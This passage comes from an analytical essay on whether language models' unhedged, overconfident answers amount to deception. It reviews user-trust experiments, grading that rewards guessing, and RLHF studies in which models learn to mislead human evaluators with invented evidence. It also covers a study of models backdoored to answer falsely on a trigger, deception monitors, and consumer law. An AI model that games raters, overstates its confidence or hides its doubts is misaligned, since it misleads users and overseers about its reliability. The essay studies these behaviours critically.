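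This gap of more than 40 percentage points is twice the one in the running example, but its size depends on the recordings that the researchers chose. They used the first two puzzles of each session, on which the AI was right less often than its overall 53%. Steyvers and colleagues similarly chose questions with an even spread of high and low internal confidence, so their models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. Someone who expects a chatbot to be right four times in five will look badly overconfident on such a set, even if that expectation is reasonable for the questions they normally ask.

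If users gave the model's answers in the running example a credence of 0.78, they would be almost perfectly calibrated, since the model is right 75% of the time. These studies therefore don't support the assumed credence of 0.95, but they do show that people often fail to notice when a system that doesn't hedge is performing poorly.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, found a much smaller gap. They asked high school graduates to judge whether an AI's answers to difficult science and mathematics problems were right, and paid them 25 cents for each correct judgement. Half the answers were wrong. The 25 people who saw only the answers judged 57% of them correct. The payment may have made them more careful, and the problems were hard enough to make people suspicious.

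Another 25 people also read an explanation arguing that the answer was correct, and they judged 66% of the answers to be correct. Palod and colleagues describe such explanations as persuasive but not informative. Their results are more favorable to the explanations than that description, because acceptance of correct answers rose from 61% to 75%, while acceptance of wrong answers rose only from about 54% to 57%. With groups this small, either change could be partly due to chance.

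### What changes when the wording admits doubt

Comparing people's credence with accuracy can't show whether the wording caused the gap, so researchers have to vary the wording. In a second experiment with 179 people, Steyvers and colleagues had the models begin their explanations with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". People's credence rose with each step for all three models. It also rose with the length of the explanation, although longer explanations didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026) found that length had a less regular effect, and that people judged medium-length answers most accurately.

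When Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's estimates were better calibrated and distinguished better between right and wrong answers. But the participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. They could see that an answer was doubtful but didn't know enough to find a better one.

Poelitz and colleagues tested five versions of the same recorded exchanges, each with a different group of about 42 people. For the third row of the table, the researchers used the correct answers to add hedges to about half of the wrong placements and none of the right ones. For the fourth row, they added hedges based on the model's own uncertainty.

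| What people saw | Likely to be right (0–100) | AI sounded confident (0–100) | Accepted right placements | Accepted wrong placements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 78 | 86 | 79% | 78% |
| Description of the chosen piece added | 67 | 86 | 79% | 57% |
| Description, with hedges on wrong placements | 56 | 59 | 74% | 36% |
| Description, with hedges based on the model's uncertainty | 62 | 57 | 60% | 50% |
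| Original message, with the puzzle board visible | 54 | 83 | 65% | 30% |

The last row shows that people who could see the board thought the AI sounded nearly as sure as before, but gave its placements a much lower chance of being right. Evaluators who measure only how confident an answer sounds could therefore overestimate the false beliefs it causes, at least among users who can check the answer.

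Hedges can also lower people's confidence in correct placements. About three in ten of the hedges based on the model's uncertainty were on correct placements, and people accepted 49% of these, compared with 87% when the same placements had no hedge. People also accepted slightly more of the wrong placements that the hedges missed, 62% instead of 56%. This difference may be due to chance, or people may have taken the missing hedge as a sign that the AI was sure. A model that hedges in the wrong places could then lead people to trust it too little on some answers and too much on others.

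Stated confidence sometimes has only a small effect on how accurate people think an answer is. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed each of 5,151 American adults one chatbot exchange about caring for a plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The answer was either right or wrong, and some people also saw an indication of high or low confidence. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 on average and low-confidence answers at 3.62. Most of the confidence indicators were labels or percentages below the answer, which may have been easier to ignore than wording within it. Wrong answers averaged 3.63, close to the 3.78 for right ones, even though one wrong answer told people to water a snake plant every day.

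In interviews with eight chatbot users, Warren and colleagues also found that people disagree about what a confidence figure means. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate. One took high confidence to mean that the system had already checked the answer. Even a figure that is well calibrated as the chance of being right could lead that person to believe, falsely, that the answer had been checked.

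### Beliefs that users bring with them

Users may already expect a chatbot to be right before they read its first answer. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, ran four experiments in which people answered reasoning questions, discussed some of them with an advisor, and then answered again. The researchers told the advisors which answer to argue for, right or wrong. In the fourth experiment, when an advisor disagreed with a participant in their first conversation, GPT-5 persuaded the participant 83% of the time, compared with 50% for human advisors. Participants relied heavily on the AI from the start, and relied on it less when they found out that it was wrong.

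GPT-5 wrote messages about four times as long as the human advisors did, so its early success may come from its arguments as well as from people's expectations. But if users do arrive with high expectations, unhedged answers would maintain a false belief about reliability without creating it. Maintaining a false belief is enough under Shi and colleagues' definition but not under Park and colleagues', which refers only to inducing false beliefs. On Tarsney's definition, wording that doesn't change the user's estimate of reliability isn't deceptive on that question. Users' high expectations may themselves come from years of reading unhedged answers, but an experiment lasting less than an hour can't show this.

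### Subjects, languages and expertise

The effect of overconfident wording would hardly be systematic if it misled only a few people on a few questions. The evidence covers several subjects, but the size of the error varies. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, people rated medical answers as slightly less accurate than the others (3.6 compared with about 3.7), whichever indicator they saw.

The difficulty of the questions probably matters more. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Moore (2026) tested commercially available models and found that they were overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones. The study did not measure users' beliefs, but a user who accepted the models' estimates would be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, so the average could hide errors in both directions.

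In the cross-language study, people relied on strongly worded openings 55% of the time in French, 62% in German, 66% in English and 79% in Japanese. The same bilingual people answered in Japanese and English, so differences between participants can't fully explain the gap between those two languages. They also relied more on hedged openings in Japanese. Japanese speakers hedge more often, so a hedge may convey less doubt in Japanese. Translating a well-calibrated English hedge word for word could therefore produce an overconfident Japanese answer.

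Knowing a subject seems to help people judge AI answers less than they might expect. Steyvers and colleagues asked participants how well they would do on each topic without help. Those who expected to get more than half the questions right judged GPT-3.5's answers no better than the rest, with calibration errors of 0.289 and 0.292. However, people may misjudge how much they know. In the first two experiments by Jones and colleagues, the first conversation was about a question participants had felt sure of, so some of them probably knew enough to spot a bad argument. When the AI disagreed with them, it persuaded 84% of them if it was right and 57% if it was wrong.

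People also differ in how much they trust chatbots to begin with. Among the people who explained their choices in *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 19 said they trust chatbots by default, 31 said they distrust them, and most mentioned neither. Average credence could therefore look well calibrated even if some users believe too much and others too little.

### Repeated use with and without feedback

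People might learn to discount a model that keeps getting things wrong. Jones and colleagues tested this with an AI that argued for the right answer in all of the first four conversations, in half of them, or in none. In their first experiment, with 123 students and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the students learned the right answer after each conversation. In the fifth conversation, the AI always argued against the student's own answer. It persuaded 95% of students if it had been right every time, 80% if it had been right half the time, and 61% if it had always been wrong.

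When 128 other students received no feedback, the figures were 90%, 88% and 89%. In a third experiment, the researchers randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not, and the fifth question was the one each person had answered correctly and was most sure of. With feedback, an AI that had always been right until then persuaded 67% of people to give up their correct answer, and one that had always been wrong persuaded 21%. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance.

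In these experiments, people's ratings of the AI's errors also diverged from how often they followed its advice. Without feedback, people who had talked to an AI that was always wrong rated the frequency of its errors at 4.0 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 3.0 among people whose AI was always right. If a false belief means a mistaken view of the AI's reliability, some people in the first group had begun to correct theirs, yet they followed its advice just as often as the second group.

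Even people who got feedback and recognized that the AI was unreliable couldn't tell whether it was making honest mistakes or someone had told it to mislead them. They thought the two explanations were about equally likely.

These experiments are weaker evidence about ordinary overconfidence, because the researchers had told the AI to be as persuasive as possible. The third experiment included a closer match, in which some people saw only one flat sentence saying which answer was correct. Only 17% of them changed their answer, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation. They had been about 95% sure of their own answer, which was right. A bare assertion seems to have little effect on people who already know the answer, but most people don't ask a chatbot questions they can already answer.

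### What these studies can't show about ordinary use

Outside the laboratory, people rarely learn straight away whether an answer was right, but they do get some feedback. Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American chatbot users in 2025. In that survey, 81% said they had received inaccurate information from a chatbot in the past 30 days, and 39 people said they never checked answers. But people can only report the errors they noticed, and they may overstate how often they check.

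The experiments also made people judge each answer, which probably made them more attentive than usual. But some tasks prevented them from looking anything up, which is an easy way to correct a false belief in everyday life. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) also points out that laboratory studies usually ask people to accept or reject a single recommendation. Chatbot users rephrase questions, ask for changes and combine parts of several replies, so it is hard to say which answer they have accepted.

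Some false beliefs would exist without the model. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), people were too sure of their own answers whether or not they could use language models. Among answers they were completely sure of, people with access averaged about 45% accuracy and people without it about 35%. Access reduced overconfidence but did not eliminate it. Any verdict based on a model's effects therefore depends on the baseline.

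Conversation logs record what people write in ordinary use, but not what they believe or later decide. A user who replies "thanks" may have believed the answer or may be about to check it. Developers could learn more by asking a random sample of users, right after an unhedged answer, how likely they think it is to be right and how often they expect the model to be right. They could then check the answers, and ask the same users a week later whether they had acted on the answer and still believed it.

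## Why models sound surer than they should

Under an effect-based definition, evidence about what users believe is enough to decide whether an overconfident answer is deceptive. The other two kinds of definition also depend on why unhedged wording persists and whether the model left out a doubt it had.

### Grading that rewards a guess

Developers compare models by their scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and zero for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with any chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than "I don't know". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that this holds whatever the test-taker believes about the answer. They argue that models trained to do well under this grading learn to guess, as students do in exams.

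"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reports that DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, gave three different wrong dates in three attempts when asked for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew. The paper also examines ten widely used benchmarks and finds that nine mark answers simply as right or wrong. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but its guidelines suggest that admitting ignorance may score lower than a fair answer that includes invented information.

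As a remedy, they propose telling the model in each question how sure it should be before it answers. If the threshold is t, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t ÷ (1 − t) points. For a model with probability p of being right,

expected score of answering = p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)

This is above 0 only if p is greater than t. A threshold of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1 point, and 0.9 gives a penalty of 9. For 0.75 the formula gives 3, but the paper prints 2, which would match a threshold of two thirds.

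The penalties matter a great deal for a model that can tell which of its answers are likely to be right. Suppose again that version B is 85% confident in 800 of its answers and 35% confident in the other 200, and is right at those rates.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answers all 1,000 | Says "I don't know" to the 200 long shots | Says "I don't know" to everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary grading) | 750 | 680 | 0 |
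| 1 | 500 | 560 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 320 | 0 |
| 9 | −1,500 | −400 | 0 |

Under ordinary grading, the model loses 70 points by admitting ignorance on questions it is unlikely to get right. With a penalty of 1 or 3 points for each wrong answer, it gains by admitting ignorance on those questions. With a penalty of 9, it should not answer any questions, because even its better answers are less than 90% likely to be correct.

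This arithmetic explains why a model answers when it should decline, but it explains less about why the answer sounds sure. Kalai and colleagues write that right-or-wrong grading gives no credit to answers that express uncertainty. That is true of "I don't know", but a grader that only compares the final answer with a key would give "probably 1932" the same point as "1932". Their proof and survey of benchmarks also don't measure how much of a model's behaviour comes from its developers trying to raise scores.

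Even if the argument is right, a functional definition wouldn't count this kind of bluffing as deception. The grader has the answer key, so a wrong guess scores nothing, however sure it sounds. Guessing raises scores because some guesses are right. A small exception is that language models grade four of the ten benchmarks, and Kalai and colleagues note that these graders may occasionally mark an incorrect bluff as correct.

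### What raters reward

Human raters are easier to mislead because they often have no answer key. In RLHF, developers usually train a *reward model*, a program that predicts which of two answers raters would prefer, and then train the language model to score well with it. DeVilling argues that raters often prefer a confident, slightly wrong answer to an accurate, hedged one. Experimental evidence supports part of this claim.

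In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) examined base models, instruction-tuned models, reward models and the human preference data used in training to find where overconfidence comes from. They identified RLHF as a key contributor and found that the people who supplied the preferences were biased against answers that expressed uncertainty. They also ran a trivia game with 25 players, who relied on plain openings such as "The answer is" nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on openings that claimed certainty.

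A bias against hedges doesn't show that raters were misled, since they may simply dislike reading hedges. A cleaner test keeps the answer the same and changes only the stated confidence. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) attached confidence scores to pairs of responses, one of which had been marked as better. When two copies of the same response differed only in confidence score, reward models consistently rated the more confident copy higher, whether the response was the better or the worse of its pair. When the worse response had the high confidence score and the better one had the low score, the reward models often rated the worse response higher.

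So a stated level of confidence can earn reward for a bad answer. But the test added a number after the response, and readers may treat a number differently from confidence expressed in the wording. The judge was also a program trained on people's choices, so the result shows what training would reinforce but is only indirect evidence of what those people were thinking.

Liang and colleagues used RLHF to train shopping assistants to satisfy shoppers who couldn't see whether the assistant's claims were true. When the assistant had no information about the feature a shopper wanted, one of the models expressed uncertainty 62.3% of the time before RLHF and 9.7% afterwards. The association between what the assistant's information showed and what it claimed fell from 0.575 to 0.269, on a scale where 0 means no association and 1 means a perfect one.

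Instructions for raters can also rank confident wrong answers lowest. The scoring guide in *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), a method for producing preference data, has five levels for honesty. From lowest to highest, they are "confidently incorrect," unconfident and entirely wrong, "I don't know," correct but uncertain, and "correct and confident." The guide also treats an answer that expresses no uncertainty as confident.

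Even under this guide, flat wording scores best in the running example if the levels count as 1 to 5 points. With 75% accuracy, flat answers average 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 1 = 4 points, hedged answers average 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 2 = 3.5, and "I don't know" gets 3. A hedged answer is never the best choice, because flat wording scores higher when the model is right more than half the time and "I don't know" scores higher when it is right less often. For the hedge to score best at 75%, a confident error would have to score less than −1. The Brier score favours the honest hedge because it squares the errors, which five evenly spaced levels don't do.

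### Does preference training make errors harder to spot?

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on human approval makes people worse at judging answers in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used small open models, which either chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for their choice, or wrote a program. The rewards imitated human judgement. For the questions, one reward model had learned from people's verdicts on arguments, and another from the preferences of visitors to a chatbot comparison site. For the programs, the model was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study mostly relied on a few simple tests to check code.

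The researchers then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge the models' work, with 3 minutes for each question and 10 for each program. They paid more for correct judgements. RLHF barely changed how often the models were right, but people approved their work 6 to 14 percentage points more often. Where the models were wrong both before and after training, people accepted many more of the outputs produced after training.

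| Wrong outputs that people accepted | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward from verdicts on arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, reward from chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

On the story questions, people were also more likely to say they were 100% sure of a wrong answer. Wen and colleagues also trained a control model with actual correctness as the reward. It became more accurate, and when it was wrong it misled people far less. A functional definition needs this comparison because it shows that misleading behaviour grows much more when the reward depends on seeming right than when it depends on being right.

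The trained models invented more convincing evidence, argued more consistently, and wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests. None of these changes involves dropping hedges. In one example, the model begins "I think Answer B is right" both before and after training, and the trained version then supports this with made-up statistics. The study therefore supports the claim that RLHF can reward misleading raters, but it provides little evidence about why a model states a date without a hedge.

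Chandna, Fluri and Carroll also criticized its setup in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, after examining the code and re-running one of the three experiments. They found that the code cut the stories to a small fraction of their length, so that in 86% to 88% of cases the remaining text didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model was given the question, the two answers and the argument but not the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding good but not for being correct. When they reproduced the original training, the model gave the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

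They then gave both models the whole story, switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as its reward rose, whereas accuracy in the original experiment had stayed at about 50%. When they cut the story again and kept their other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. The missing text therefore accounts for most of the lost accuracy, though the newer model or the added reasoning also made some difference.

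In their critique, Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human judgements or re-run the programming task, although they found that the code also cut short roughly a third of the programming prompts. They accept that optimizing for approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has already happened in commercial systems that optimized for users' feedback. By their account, Wen and colleagues replied that limited information is part of realistic human evaluation. A commenter in the forum discussion *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* asked the AI model Fable 5 to check the code and reported that it found the shortened inputs too, along with some possible bugs.

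I don't think the disagreement affects the direction of the effect. Judges reward persuasion when they can't see the story and accuracy when they can, much like the raters in the two training histories. It is still unclear which kind of judge ordinary raters resemble. Wen and colleagues point out that much feedback comes from anonymous, untrained users who may spend a minute on each answer. A minute is enough time to look up a capital city but not to check a page of medical advice.

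### Other explanations for flat wording

Models may sound sure because the text they learned from sounds sure. Initial training fits a model to its text, and Kalai and colleagues show why this produces errors even when the text contains none. They treat the model as a judge of whether a sentence is valid: it accepts a sentence if it gives it more than a certain probability. Apart from small correction terms, the share of errors in what the model writes is then at least twice the share of sentences it misjudges:

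rate of errors in writing ≳ 2 × rate of errors in judging

Birthdays, for example, follow no pattern, and each person has 364 wrong dates and one right one. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. An encyclopedia states birthdays without hedging, so a model that imitates it will state wrong ones without hedging too. A functional definition would treat these unhedged wrong answers as errors. But imitation can't be the whole explanation, because the shopping assistants stopped expressing uncertainty only after RLHF.

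Hedges also make answers less pleasant to read. Even researchers who want models to express more doubt treat some hedges as faults. The raters' instructions in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) warn against formulaic or repetitive hedging, and tell raters to penalize qualifications that don't suit a casual conversation, even if they are well expressed. *MetaFaith* (2025) asks raters to judge how reliably a model conveys its uncertainty, and shows them three answers to each question from each version of the model, which lets them see contradictions. Someone who sees only one answer can judge its style but has little evidence of how unsure the model was.

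Finally, raters may prefer confident answers because such answers are more often right. When Zhou and colleagues asked nine models from 2023 to say how certain they were, 53% of the answers that expressed certainty were correct, compared with 32% of those that expressed doubt. A rater who knows nothing about the subject therefore does better by choosing the confident answer. This explanation is compatible with the claim that unhedged wording gets higher ratings because it misleads. Birch's definition requires a deceptive signal to exploit a habit that usually serves people well, and preferring confident answers is such a habit.

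One experiment could separate these causes. Researchers would write a confident and a hedged version of each answer, equal in length, and collect ratings from one group of people who have the correct answers and another who don't. They would train a copy of the same base model on each group's ratings, then count how often each copy sounds sure on questions it usually gets wrong.

| Cause of flat wording on long shots | Before training on ratings | After ratings without the answers | After ratings with the answers |
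|---|---|---|---|
| Copying confident text | Already common | Little change | Little change |
| Readability | Less common | Rises | Rises about as much |
| Misleading raters | Less common | Rises | Rises little or not at all |

The studies so far cover parts of this design. Wen and colleagues compared rewards for approval with rewards for correctness, but the answers changed in content as well as style. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* kept the content the same but did not compare its reward models with an answer key. The causes can also act together, and then the size of each change would matter more than its direction.

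### Doubts that the answer leaves out

Whatever caused the flat wording, a model can conceal doubt only if it has some. Models usually have some information about their own errors, but their ordinary answers rarely express it. Zhou and colleagues found that only 5% of answers to a plain question expressed any certainty or doubt. When they asked the models to express one or the other, 53% of the answers given with certainty were right, compared with 32% of those given with doubt, so the models had some information about which answers were likely to be wrong. They reported it badly, since 47% of the answers they called certain were wrong, and six of the nine models expressed certainty significantly more often than doubt.

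Asking a newer model how sure it is may not reveal its internal confidence, since the self-ratings that Zhang and colleagues collected were only weakly related to it.

A model's internal doubt can also be nearly useless for identifying its errors. In the puzzle game, 69% of the hedges that Poelitz and colleagues based on GPT-4.1's own uncertainty were on wrong placements. But about 64% of all placements were wrong, so random hedges would have done almost as well. Such a model has little useful doubt to conceal, so its flat wording is closer to version A than to version B, and expressing its doubts more faithfully would hardly help the user.

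### Belief and commitment in "Confidently Deceptive"

The word "confidence" can mean how likely a speaker thinks a claim is to be true, or how firmly the speaker stands behind it. Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026), in *Confidently Deceptive*, asked models about these separately. *Belief* is the model's rating of how likely its answer is to be factually correct. *Commitment* is its rating of how firmly it could defend the answer if someone challenged it, whether or not the answer is true. The model gives both ratings along with its answer, on ten-step scales that the researchers convert to numbers from 0.05 to 0.95. The gap between them is

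gap = commitment − belief

The main tests used three open models, Qwen3-32B, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4.7-Flash. The prompts included 100 ethical dilemmas, 300 scenarios from the DeceptionBench test that put the model under pressure to mislead, and 334 items about known facts and disinformation from the MASK test. Some instructions asked for a correct answer and others for a false one. Another model, GPT-5-Nano, read the question, reasoning and answer, and flagged responses that misled in pursuit of some other objective, a criterion based on Park and colleagues. It had instructions not to flag ordinary errors.

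When told to give a false answer, the models rated their belief in the flagged answers at about 0.05 to 0.12 on average, and their commitment at 0.21 to 0.52. When they were also told to report the highest confidence they could justify, their average commitment rose to between 0.59 and 0.85, while their belief hardly changed.

The table shows the average ratings by Qwen and GLM under ordinary instructions, with no request for a false answer. These results are more directly relevant to overconfidence.

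| | Flagged: commitment | Flagged: belief | Not flagged: commitment | Not flagged: belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, DeceptionBench | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Qwen, MASK | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| GLM, DeceptionBench | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| GLM, MASK | 0.57 | 0.26 | 0.64 | 0.75 |

In every row, commitment is higher than belief for the flagged responses and lower for the others. The models were slightly less committed to their deceptive answers than to their honest ones, but their belief in the deceptive answers was usually much lower. DeepSeek-R1 showed the same reversal, but GPT-OSS and the newer DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash gave too few usable flagged responses under these instructions for a reliable comparison.

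The low belief might have come from the prompt, so Asad and colleagues showed each answer to the same model again in a new conversation, with only the original question. Qwen and GLM still rated the flagged answers at 0.16 to 0.56 on average, compared with 0.77 to 0.81 for the others.

To see whether commitment matters to readers, the researchers gave annotators pairs of flagged responses to the same prompt and asked which was more likely to influence their own thinking or decision. Annotators chose the response with higher commitment in 37 of 47 usable comparisons (78%, with a 95% confidence interval from 64% to 89%). One response in each pair came from the ordinary Qwen model and the other from a copy the researchers had trained on unethical choices, so the two could differ in content and style as well as commitment. More than half of all annotations concerned the ethical dilemmas, where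 being influenced may mean agreeing with a moral argument.

A model's commitment is also only loosely related to how confident its response sounds to readers, with a correlation of 0.32 across 231 responses. On average, responses scored 7.6 out of 10 for how confident they sounded and 6.6 for the model's commitment. Responses that annotators judged deceptive sounded about as confident as the rest (7.4 compared with 7.9). This last comparison is the closest the study comes to version B or C, because the tone stayed much the same while the reported belief was usually lower.

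The study is weaker evidence about ordinary overconfident answers. Both ratings are self-reports, which may depend on the question's wording and may not match any internal estimate. Many of the prompts also call for something misleading. In one DeceptionBench scenario, a salesperson has to convince customers that a counterfeit fashion item is authentic. Qwen suggested describing the item's luxurious qualities without naming a brand, and rated its own commitment at 0.75 and its belief at 0.05. But a sales strategy isn't a factual claim, so the low belief rating may reflect disapproval of the plan rather than doubt about a fact.

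When a model like version B gives a typical overconfident answer, it thinks the answer is probably right. But a model that rates its answer at 0.05 is saying something it reports to be false, which on Marsili's account is closer to a lie than to an overstatement. The monitor was told to exclude ordinary errors, so the study can't show how many of those errors the model doubted without saying so.

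It is also uncertain whether the models, while writing, used what they later reported. When the researchers showed Qwen its own deceptive responses and a definition of deception, it recognized 88% to 95% of them as deceptive. But they found no evidence that the corresponding internal signal was active when it wrote them. A model that recognizes a problem only when asked may not have had it in mind while writing, unlike a person who leaves out a doubt on purpose.

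Training can change either rating. The copy of Qwen trained on about 22,000 unethical choices became more committed to its deceptive answers, by about 0.1 on both DeceptionBench and MASK, while its belief in them barely changed. The training examples contained no confidence ratings and no instruction to deceive. Other models had been trained to give false answers only when the prompt contains a trigger, such as a female name. Two of these models rated their belief in the false answers at 0.84 and 0.87. They resemble version A, and a definition that requires the speaker to disbelieve its claim would not count their answers as deception, even though someone deliberately trained them to answer falsely.

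### How often each version occurs

None of these studies sorts a sample of ordinary overconfident answers into versions A, B and C, but some of the measurements allow a rough estimate. The total overconfidence of a model's wording splits into two parts:

worded confidence − accuracy = (internal confidence − accuracy) + (worded confidence − internal confidence)

The difference between internal confidence and accuracy is how much the model overestimates itself, as in version A. The difference between worded and internal confidence is how much its wording overstates its own estimate, as in version B. For the small DeepSeek model that Gani and colleagues tested, the two differences added up to 0.20, which is worded confidence (0.83) minus accuracy (0.63).

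| Measure of internal confidence | Overestimates itself (like A) | Wording overstates the estimate (like B) |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.28 | −0.08 |
| Hidden states | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Repeated sampling | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Between half and all of this model's overconfidence therefore looks like version A, depending on the measure. These are averages for one small model's reasoning on competition mathematics, so the proportions could differ elsewhere. The small open model that Ni and colleagues studied also had internal confidence that was generally too high, which is consistent with this result. Ordinary overconfidence is probably most often a mixture of A and B, where the internal estimate is too high and the wording also hides the estimate's information about which answers are weak. The share that looks like B should be larger for models whose internal confidence is well calibrated,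 because an unhedged answer then leaves out an accurate doubt.

Version C appears to be much rarer when people ask ordinary questions. OpenAI's monitors flagged no more than about 2% of responses from o1 and GPT-5, even counting other kinds of misreporting. Those counts depend on the doubt appearing in the written reasoning, so they would miss a model that leaves its doubt out there too. Rates were higher on DeceptionBench, whose scenarios give the model a reason to mislead, unlike a question about a bridge or a birthday. Under ordinary instructions, Asad and colleagues' monitor flagged 57% of GLM's responses to DeceptionBench and 47% of Qwen's, compared with 11% of GPT-OSS's and about 5% of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's.

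## How law treats deception without intent

Regulators who apply consumer law can call a business's conduct deceptive without asking what anyone believed. They look at what the business does and how customers are likely to understand it. American courts have accepted this approach since at least the 1930s. Regulators therefore don't need a study that sorts ordinary overconfident answers into versions A, B and C, and no such study exists.

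In 1938, the New York department store Gimbel Brothers bought leftover cloth and advertised it as "woolens", although much of it was wool mixed with rayon or cotton. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that polices unfair business practices, ordered the store to stop. The store replied that it had made a single unintentional mistake. In *Gimbel Bros. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1941), the Second Circuit noted that the FTC had not found the store even negligent, but held that the effect on buyers was the same whether or not the advertiser knew the truth. The purpose of the law, the court wrote, was "protection of the public, not punishment of a wrongdoer". The FTC's order still let the store advertise mixed cloth as wool if it stated the percentage of each material. A model whose output states that about three in four of its answers are right gives users much the same kind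 of information.

Later courts cite the U.S. Supreme Court's *Federal Trade Commission v. Algoma Lumber Co* (1934) for the rule that the law covers false descriptions "however innocently made". The case concerned companies that sold ponderosa, a yellow pine, as "California white pine". Sellers had used the name in California, New Mexico and Arizona since about 1880, but as sales spread east, it misled builders who knew genuine white pine and expected the same durable wood. The Supreme Court rejected a lower court's reasoning that the two woods were so similar that misled buyers lost nothing. Unhedged wording could become misleading in a similar way. It does little harm in an encyclopedia that is nearly always right, but it misleads people when a less reliable source uses it.

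### The FTC's three steps

The FTC (1983) drew the principles of such cases together in a policy statement, written as a letter to a congressional committee. It treats conduct as deceptive if three conditions hold:

1. There is a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead.
2. It is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances.
3. It is *material*, which means that it is likely to affect what consumers choose or do with regard to a product.

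At the first step, the FTC considers the overall impression and doesn't have to find that anyone was actually misled. An omission counts if it leaves a false impression, but a company doesn't have to disclose everything that would be useful to know. A disclaimer may not correct a false impression. Listerine's maker admitted that the mouthwash could not absolutely prevent colds but then promised fewer of them, and the FTC held that the admission was not enough.

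At the second step, a company isn't responsible for foolish readings. Selling Danish pastry made elsewhere is not deceptive, even though a few people may think it all comes from Denmark. But misleading a significant minority of reasonable consumers is enough, which would matter for chatbots because some people trust them far more than others do. The FTC also considers how familiar the public is with a product. As more people learn that chatbots make mistakes, the same unhedged answer could become less deceptive, even if the model doesn't change.

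The materiality requirement excludes trivial falsehoods. The FTC presumes that explicit claims are material, along with claims about health, safety, cost or how well a product works. In the running example, a wrong year for a bridge's opening rarely affects what a user does, but a false belief that the chatbot is right 95% of the time can affect whether people use it, pay for it and check its answers. That belief could therefore be material even if every question were trivial, and even when the answer was correct.

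Versions A, B and C get the same result at every step. The rule that fits version A best is in a footnote to the statement. Advertising is also deceptive if the advertiser lacks a reasonable basis for its claims, because an objective claim implies that the advertiser has one. A developer that promotes version A as a reliable source of answers without ever measuring its accuracy could be sincere and still lack a reasonable basis.

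*Algorithmic UDAP* (2025), named after the legal term "unfair or deceptive acts and practices", applies the FTC's approach to chatbots that advise people on subjects such as tax and health. It argues that a disclaimer is unlikely to undo the impression that such a system provides reliable information, and that a model which misleads a legally protected group more than other people could be both deceptive and discriminatory. These are proposals for how to use the law. The FTC's statement is about advertising and sales, and it doesn't settle whether each answer from a chatbot counts as a claim by the company that runs it.

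### Misleading practices in EU law

Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (*Directive 2005/29/EC*, 2005), a commercial practice is misleading if it contains false information or if its overall presentation is likely to deceive the average consumer. The EU's Court of Justice explained in *Trento Sviluppo v AGCM* (2013) that the practice must also be likely to lead the consumer to a "transactional decision" that they would not otherwise make. This requirement is the EU's counterpart to materiality, and it covers decisions directly related to a purchase as well as the purchase itself.

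The European Parliament and Council also require member states to let courts or authorities stop unfair practices without proof of loss, intention or negligence. The CJEU went further in its *Judgment in Case C-435/11. CHS Tour Services GmbH v Team4 Travel GmbH* (2013) and held that a practice that misleads consumers is unfair even without proof that the trader fell short of professional standards. A developer could therefore take all reasonable care with version A and still breach the rule.

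Under EU consumer law, a single unintentional error can count as a misleading commercial practice. In the CJEU's *UPC Magyarorszag* (2015), a Hungarian telecoms company had given one subscriber wrong information, which cost the subscriber extra money. According to Legalcy Avocats' *Illustration of the notion of disloyal commercial practice by companies against consumers*, a Budapest court had cancelled the company's fine because the company had not meant to mislead, the clerical error was isolated, and the customer could have found the right information elsewhere. The CJEU nevertheless held that giving the wrong information was a misleading practice. The term "practice" therefore includes one-off errors, which the word "systematic" excludes from the definition by Park and colleagues, and a single wrong answer from a paid chatbot could in principle qualify.

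### "The objective, or the effect"

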